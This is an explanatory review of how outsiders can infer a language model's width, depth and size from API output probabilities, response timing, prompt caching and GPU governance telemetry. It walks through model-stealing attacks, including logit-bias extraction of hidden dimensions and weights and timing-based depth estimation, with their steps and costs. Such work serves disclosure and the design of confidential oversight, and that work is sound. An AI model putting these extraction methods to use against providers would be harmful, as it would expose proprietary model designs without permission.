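Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured width from a model's output scores rather than from timing. A model's last layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, from a list of activations whose length is the model's width. If the width is 2,048, at most 2,048 lists of scores can be independent, and every other list is a weighted sum of those. An attacker who collects enough lists can therefore find the width by counting the independent ones.

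Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned the scores for every token. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score through a setting called logit bias. The researchers used this setting to raise four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fixed fifth token, and worked through the vocabulary in groups of four.

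With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers also recovered the last layer's weights, up to an unknown linear transformation, for $4 in ada and $12 in babbage. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, so it does not reveal a model's depth.

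OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing logit bias, or refusing requests that combine it with probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. They also showed that a provider could mislead an attacker by adding random numbers to the last layer's input, which made a version of GPT-2 that is 768 wide look 1,024 wide.

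### What customers can still learn

Most commercial providers now give a probability only for the token the model actually picks, and no longer let customers adjust the scores, according to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. Their attack, NightVision, works within these limits. They tested it on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion weights. It uses timing for depth but not for width:

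| Property | Evidence | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Output probabilities | 23% |
| Depth | Time to first token, divided by the width | About 50%* |
| Number of weights | Calculated from width and depth | About 50%* |

*For models with at least 3 billion weights, when the attacker already knows the true width.

NightVision finds the width by counting independent lists of scores, as Carlini and colleagues did. But the attacker now sees only one score per request, so filling in a list requires prompts that make the model pick tokens almost at random. Ellis and colleagues used 20,000 short strings of random characters, such as emoji and Braille, and sent each one up to a million times. They came within 10% of the width for 12 models, and found it exactly for 4 of those. For Llama 3.1 8B, even a million repetitions were too few, and the method placed the width between 1,655 and 3,077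 when it is 4,096.

The full attack takes 20 billion requests and about 800 billion tokens, which would cost $800,000 at $1 per million tokens. At 1,000 requests a second, it would take more than seven months, and a provider would almost certainly notice.

The timing step is much cheaper, at 10 million tokens, or $10 at the same price. The attacker sends long prompts and asks for a single token in reply, so that attention takes up most of the time. Ellis and colleagues model this time as

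time = β × blocks × prompt length² × width + α

where α and β are constants that the attacker finds by timing models of known architecture. The measurement therefore gives only the product of depth and width, and the attacker has to divide by the width from the first step. Ellis and colleagues did not try to get the width from timing as well, because differences in hardware and software would confuse a formula with more terms.

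The researchers report an average error of 53% for depth. An error of that size would put a 32-block model at about 15 or 49 blocks. Some errors were smaller, such as 16% for Qwen2.5-7B, but errors for models with fewer than 3 billion weights were often above 100%. When the researchers used their own estimates of width for a group of larger models, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for the number of weights. The depth error is lower than with the true width, so either some errors cancelled out or this group was easier.

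The tests also gave the attacker several advantages. Ellis and colleagues ran the models on their own GPUs, one request at a time, and did not test a commercial service. They chose the prompt lengths using each model's true dimensions, and used the true proportions of its blocks, where available, to calculate the number of weights. An attacker facing a secret design would have to guess both.

The formula also assumes that every block uses ordinary attention. Many blocks in the Qwen3.5 models instead use a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the prompt length. These models did not fit the same line as the others, and the formula would undercount their blocks.

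### Timing results from commercial services

Two studies have used timing to learn about the design of commercial models, though neither measured depth or width. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether services store their work on a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. This prompt cache is separate from the processor caches that other programs can spy on. The researchers sent 5,000-token prompts, followed by prompts that shared the first 95% but ended differently. A faster reply to the second prompt meant the service had reused its earlier work.

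A decoder-only transformer can reuse its work on the beginning of an input when the ending changes, because each token attends only to earlier tokens. In an encoder, every token attends to all the others, so the model has to start again. Gu and colleagues detected reuse in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. This was evidence that the model is decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

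At least five providers changed their services after Gu and colleagues warned them, for example by no longer sharing stored prompts between organisations. That change protects other customers' prompts but does not hide this fact about the architecture, because a customer can run the test using only their own prompts.

The research group Epoch AI measured how the time to first token grew as prompts lengthened from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. On its fitted curve for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, adding 10,000 tokens increased the time by 0.07 seconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and by 0.22 seconds for a prompt of 1 million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was about 0.13 seconds at any length, so Sonnet 5 probably makes much less use of ordinary attention than Terra. The measurements took only 72 requests for Terra and 112 for Sonnet 5. The results for Claude Opus 5 were too noisy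 to be conclusive, since the plausible range for its curvature included both zero and Terra's value.

Terra's curve also shows why the ratio of the two kinds of work may not give the width of a real model. The part that grows with the square of the prompt length would equal the proportional part at about 690,000 tokens. If Terra consisted of blocks like those of Llama 3.1 8B, and the chip did both kinds of work equally efficiently, the two parts would be equal when the number of tokens was 13 times the model's width. Terra would then be about 53,000 wide, over three times the width of the largest Llama 3 model. More likely, many of its layers use a form of attention that takes less compute.

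Customers can also estimate a model's total size from its speed and price. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens. He compared these figures with the likely cost of running GPT-4 and estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion weights, but warned that he could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

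*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly, rather than from timing, since a larger model can store more facts. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models, but its estimates can still be off by a factor of about three in either direction. Neither method gives the model's depth or width.

### Batching, routing, speculative decoding and network delay

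A model's speed is a poor guide to its size partly because the provider can choose the speed. Batching more customers' requests together makes each token cheaper but slower. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) treats the batch size and the number of GPUs as choices that balance speed against cost. A customer who receives tokens slowly can't tell whether the model is large or the provider is saving money. Requests may also wait in a queue, which can only add time, so Epoch AI checked its results with statistical models that treat part of the noise as extra delay.

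Routing also adds variation, because a provider can send identical requests to different machines. At first, Epoch AI's times for Claude Sonnet 5 typically varied by 0.32 seconds at 100,000 tokens. This fell to 0.14 seconds when every prompt began with the same stored passage, perhaps because the requests then went to the same machines. Each prompt had a new 16-digit number after that passage, so that the service could not reuse its work on the rest of the prompt.

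Speculative decoding mainly affects the gaps between tokens. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Several tokens arrive together if the draft is right, but only one may arrive if it is wrong. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that the number of tokens per pass follows a pattern specific to each prompt and answer. The gaps therefore depend on the text as well as the model, so a customer can't assume that each gap is the time for a single pass. Ellis and colleagues and Epoch AI largely avoided this problem by timing only the first token.

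Network delay is easier to correct for than differences in hardware. Duddu and colleagues describe the response time of a remote service as the processing time multiplied by a constant, plus network delay and random variation. Averaging many requests reduces the random variation. Subtracting the time for a one-token prompt, as Ellis and colleagues did on their own servers, removes most of the fixed delay. The constant is harder to find because it depends on hardware the customer can't see. When Ellis and colleagues moved between A100 and H200 GPUs, they had to time a set of other models on the new GPU to correct for the difference, and the average error was again about 50%.

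More than half of the services that Gu and colleagues tested included the server's processing time in their replies, often in undocumented fields, so customers could exclude network delay from their measurements.

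## What governance logs record and what each would expose

The governance logs now in use, and those closest to becoming law, are mainly meant to show where chips are. They hold no memory addresses or records of individual kernels, so nobody could use them to work out a network's layers one at a time. Researchers have proposed logs that would show what chips are computing, and some of these could expose much more.

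### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as software for monitoring large groups of GPUs. A program called the agent collects telemetry on each server and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, where the customer can view it. Nvidia described the service at the time as "opt-in" and said it would monitor memory bandwidth, among other things.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs, in order to catch smuggling. The providers will use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It estimates their location from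 server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The agent can collect much more than a location check needs. The readings on NVIDIA's list that bear most on architecture are:

- the fraction of clock cycles in which the memory interface is active
- the amount of GPU memory in use
- the bytes sent and received over NVLink and PCIe
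- the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are active, with separate readings for integer, 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic

The tensor-core readings could help resolve an ambiguity in the Llama calculations, where half-byte and two-byte weights both gave plausible dimensions. Integer activity suggests that the model uses a compressed number format. But the readings show the format of the arithmetic, which may differ from that of the stored weights, because software often stores weights in half a byte each and converts them to 16-bit numbers before multiplying.

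The list also includes all nine signals that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training, and all seven from the MIT contest on identifying known networks. The main difference is that the agent checks the machine and exports its readings only once a minute by default, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*, so one of Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows would usually contain one reading or none. But the operator can shorten both intervals to one second, the rate used in their study. Changing these settings could therefore turn a log kept to prove where chips are into one that can be used to detect training.

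Operators can also make the log less detailed by leaving all the readings out of the exports, or by turning off the component that appears to supply the tensor-core, link and finer memory readings. An example in Nvidia's instructions turns off that component and exports only every two minutes. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes sending data to a remote service as optional, and according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers can set how long the service keeps the data. It is unclear how many of these choices the new requirement will leave to overseas providers, because Nvidia's announcement mentions only identity and location.

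To reassure customers, Nvidia has published the agent's source code, describes the agent as read-only, and lets customers inspect a sample of its output. These measures help a customer confirm that the agent does not copy weights or user data, but they don't prevent someone from drawing conclusions about a model from the readings. Nvidia, which holds the log, also develops language models and so competes with some of the developers whose chips the log covers.

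### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, also targets smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips. This could be any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that helps verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department would choose among about four options.

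These options include facility inspections, statements from the company and location pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). None of them requires a record of memory traffic.

A ping puts an upper limit on the distance between a chip and a trusted server. The server sends a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The log would contain the chip's identity, the time and the delay. If the chip had to complete a ping whenever it came online, as in the strictest option, the log would also show when a company switched on its chips and how many it had. That could be commercially sensitive, but it would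 not reveal the layers of a model running on the chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require GPUs to have a licence to operate, but checking a licence would not require recording memory traffic either.

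The act was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) describes this as the first time he had signalled support. The defence bill's text was still not public the next day, so the final wording could differ from the March version.

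### Proposals for checking what chips compute

Location records can't show whether a company has broken a rule on training. The three kinds of check in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara and colleagues, would each need different evidence.

Compute accounting requires the number of chips, how long they ran and how busy they were. It doesn't require memory traffic, and the total reveals little about the model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, so an observer could estimate the number of weights by dividing the total number of operations by 120 and taking the square root. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The observer's estimate would be 77 billion weights, almost ten times too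 high, because Meta used far more text per weight than the rule of thumb assumes.

Workload classification needs readings that change over time, such as Rahman and Tajdari's one-second telemetry, which includes memory activity. A classifier could report only its decision and discard the readings.

Detailed verification requires the most information. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that the chip occasionally log a snapshot of the model's weights. The snapshot can be a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that reveals neither their values nor their dimensions. The developer later hands over a record of the training run, and an inspector repeats part of the run to check that it produces weights with the same hash. This doesn't involve memory traffic, but the computer that repeats the training needs the whole architecture. The log itself reveals almost nothing, so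 confidentiality depends on whether both sides trust that computer.

Some proposals put the monitoring equipment outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers attaching separate devices to AI hardware, including network taps and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The oversight is meant to be confidential, and neither type of device records traffic between a GPU and its own memory, but a network tap could still reveal a model's width.

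A network tap that measures traffic between GPUs could expose a model's width. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with its blocks divided into 16 stages on different GPUs, and each stage passed its activations to the next. The model is 16,384 wide, so at two bytes per number, each token adds 32,768 bytes to the traffic between two stages. Someone who knew the number of tokens and the number format could calculate the width from the volume of traffic, even if the traffic was encrypted. A tap, much like a log of kernels, would therefore need to process its measurements inside a protected device.

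### What each type of log would contain

The experiments described earlier give a rough idea of how much each type of log could reveal:

| Log | Useful information it contains | Strongest relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Address trace | Layer order, connections, times, and sizes of weights and activations | Hua and colleagues narrowed AlexNet to 24 candidates and SqueezeNet to nine, assuming repeated modules |
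| Bytes and duration of each kernel | Layer order, times and approximate sizes | Li and colleagues' simulated attacker recovered layer sequences with an error rate of 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Totals for a whole run | Kernel names, number of calls and total times | Anwar and colleagues identified all 60 known networks |
| One-second averages | Memory activity, memory in use and power | Rahman and Tajdari detected training with 98.2% accuracy |
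| Yes-or-no result computed on site | The answer to one question | No attack; WAVE shows that counters can support a check on model size |

These results come from different tasks, so the percentages are not comparable. The important difference is that an address trace or a per-kernel log (the first two rows) can support reconstruction, while experiments with the other logs have only identified a known network or classified the work.

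None of the schemes above needs an address trace, whereas WAVE's checks do need per-kernel records.

### What a one-second average hides

A decoding step is one pass through a language model that produces the next token for every user in the batch. For Llama 3.1 8B at two bytes per weight, each step reads about 15 gigabytes of weights. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, which limits it to about 223 steps a second.

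Suppose a log shows that the memory was busy for half of one second. That corresponds to about 1.68 terabytes, but the average only gives the amount read per step multiplied by the number of steps. Many combinations have the same product:

| Weights read per step | Steps per second | Total read |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gigabytes | 560 | 1.68 terabytes |
| 15 gigabytes | 112 | 1.68 terabytes |
| 60 gigabytes | 28 | 1.68 terabytes |

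Recording for longer would not help if the work stayed the same, since a day of identical averages contains no more information than one.

The amount of memory in use can rule out some of these combinations. A chip using 16 gigabytes of memory can't be reading 60 gigabytes of weights per step. It could still be running the 3-gigabyte model, with the rest of the memory holding keys and values from earlier tokens.

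The start of a job may be more informative. Serving programs such as vLLM load the weights before they reserve most of the remaining memory. A log sampled every second might therefore show memory use rising to about 16 gigabytes, pausing, and then jumping, though a log sampled every minute would probably miss this.

A known token count separates the two factors when the model serves one user at a time, as in the earlier A100 example, but not when it serves many at once. If the H100 serves 32 users at once and completes 112 steps a second, it generates 3,584 tokens a second. Dividing 1.68 terabytes by 3,584 gives about 0.47 gigabytes per token, which underestimates the model's size by a factor of 32.

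The tensor-core reading could avoid that problem, because a chip reads the weights once for the whole batch but does the arithmetic separately for each token. Each token needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. In this example, the chip would do about 54 trillion operations a second, or 5.4% of an H100's maximum for 16-bit numbers. Dividing by 3,584 tokens a second and then by two gives the correct 7.5 billion weights. But the reading measures how often the tensor cores were active, not how many useful operations they completed. The cores are often only partly filled when a batch is small, so this method would tend to overestimate the model's size.

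Long conversations are another source of error. Llama 3.1 8B stores 131,072 bytes of keys and values for each token of a conversation and rereads them all at every step. With 32 users at 8,000 tokens each, that adds about 34 gigabytes to the 15 gigabytes of weights read at each step. An observer who assumed that all the traffic was weights would estimate 24 billion weights instead of 8 billion.

This extra traffic could also help an observer who knew the number of steps and the length of each conversation. As conversations grew, the traffic per step would rise by 131,072 bytes for every stored token, a figure the observer could find by comparing different times of day. At two bytes per number, this figure equals 4 times the number of blocks times the width of the keys (4 × 32 × 1,024). It adds a constraint on the number of blocks and the width, but still doesn't separate them. None of the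 telemetry studies tested this, and companies would be unlikely to give an inspector such detailed records of their users' conversations.

### Training reveals more from a per-kernel log

Rules on AI development mostly cover training, but most of the reconstruction experiments observed finished networks. Some methods are harder to use during training. For example, Hua and colleagues located the weights in memory by looking for regions that the chip reads but never writes. During training, the chip rewrites the weights at every update.

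Training could make layer sizes easier to calculate, though. For each weight matrix, the chip performs three multiplications. One computes the layer's outputs, another how the error depends on its inputs, and the third how to change its weights. The results have different shapes, and together their sizes determine the matrix's dimensions.

Take a feed-forward matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, and suppose the chip trains it on 8,192 tokens at once. At two bytes per number, a per-kernel log would show these amounts:

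| Result | Dimensions | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 8,192 × 14,336 | 234,881,024 |
| Error for each input | 8,192 × 4,096 | 67,108,864 |
| Changes to the weights | 4,096 × 14,336 | 117,440,512 |

Multiplying the last two amounts and dividing by the first cancels the numbers of tokens and outputs. This leaves 33,554,432, which is two bytes times the square of the number of inputs. Halving it and taking the square root gives 4,096 inputs. Similar calculations give 14,336 outputs and 8,192 tokens.

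This method doesn't require the observer to assume that one matrix is square, as the calculation for a finished model did. It also works better when a matrix is split across chips. If four chips each hold a quarter of this matrix's outputs, the log from one chip gives 4,096 inputs, which is the model's true width, and 3,584 outputs. The calculation for a finished model gave a width of 2,048 in the same situation.

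This example is a calculation from known dimensions, and none of the reconstruction experiments tested it. It assumes the software writes each of the three results once, in the same number format. But training programs often add up the changes to the weights in four-byte numbers, or combine one of these multiplications with another operation. The observer would have to recognise both cases, and the number format would remain uncertain.

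### What would limit reconstruction at large scale

Large models run on many chips, so a record from one chip covers only part of the design. Meta split Llama 3.1 405B into 16 stages and each stage into eight pieces, which spread one copy of the model over 128 GPUs. An attacker who monitored a single eight-GPU server might see only one stage, or about eight of the model's 126 blocks. That could reveal the matrix sizes, but it wouldn't reveal the total number of blocks.

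A governance log that covers the whole cluster largely removes this obstacle because it includes every piece of the model. Identical copies of the model also give repeated measurements of the same layers. Someone reading the log must first work out which chips hold pieces of the same copy. NVLink traffic could help, since GPUs that share a matrix exchange results at the same times. However, NVIDIA's counters include packet headers as well as data, which makes exact calculations harder.

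Unfamiliar designs are harder to recover. If a company invents a new type of layer, InferNet and DeepSniffer may both be unable to interpret the sequence of kernels it produces. Someone reading the log might still find the dimensions of the layer's matrix multiplications without understanding how the layer combines them. The log would then expose the model's size and the repetition of its blocks, but perhaps not the idea that made the design valuable.

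Merging kernels usually hides activations but leaves the weight matrices visible, as in the Llama examples. But if a program ran an entire pass through the model as one kernel, a per-kernel log would contain one line per pass and be no more useful than a total.

A developer could merge or split kernels to hide a design. This might raise suspicion in an inspection, because a company could use the same methods to hide a forbidden training run.

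### Why a log can be worse than an attack

An attacker has to get a probe, a sensor or a program close enough to the victim's chip to take measurements. Someone reading a governance log doesn't need that access, because the chip's operator collects the measurements. This matters most for data-centre GPUs, whose in-package memory is hard to probe.

The measurements would also be less noisy, because a log can record readings separately for each GPU, while an attacker who times a shared cache has to separate the victim's work from everything else on the processor. Fleet Intelligence also records the GPU's model and serial number, and the versions of its driver and of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Someone reading the log would therefore know which hardware and software to use when profiling known networks for comparison.

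A continuous log would also capture rare events that an attacker with a few minutes of access would probably miss. The start of a job may reveal the size of the weights, and a crash or a change in the number of users may show which chips work together. Retention also matters, because someone could return to old records with better methods or after learning something new about the company. By default, Fleet Intelligence's agent keeps readings on the server for 24 hours, but the copies in the cloud service have their own retention period.

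Storing many companies' logs in one shared service adds the risk that a single breach exposes every customer's records, whereas an attack on one developer's chip yields information about that one developer.

Logs have some advantages over attacks for the developer. A regulator can limit who reads them, and the developer knows what they contain. Some attacks also require choosing the model's inputs, which log readers usually can't do.

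### Yes-or-no results

The safest log would contain only the answer to the regulator's question. A protected program on the developer's machine could read detailed counters, check whether the model was below a size limit, sign the answer and delete the readings. The inspector would have to trust the program and the counters, but wouldn't need to see the number of kernels or the bytes they moved.

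Yes-or-no answers can reveal a number if the inspector can keep changing the question. Suppose a model has between 1 billion and 1 trillion weights. The inspector could ask whether it has more than about 32 billion, the geometric midpoint, and then keep splitting the remaining range the same way. After seven answers, the top of the range would be only about 6% above the bottom. A rule that fixed the threshold in advance would prevent this, as would a program that answered only one question about each model.

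The wording of the permitted questions matters as much as their number, because questions about width or the number of blocks would reveal the network's depth and width, while the total number of weights alone would not.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have reconstructed a frontier-scale model from any of these logs. DeepSniffer reconstructed only image classifiers, and the telemetry studies did not attempt reconstruction. WAVE is closest to the governance case, but it checks claims about a language model's size rather than recovering a secret design.

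Researchers could test this without access to a confidential model. They could train or run Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster, remove the kernel names from the profiles, and ask a separate team to recover the dimensions Meta has published. To prevent the team from recognising the model, the researchers could change its width, depth and number of heads before recording it. Repeating the test with one-second and one-minute telemetry would show how much detail a log can contain before it exposes the design.
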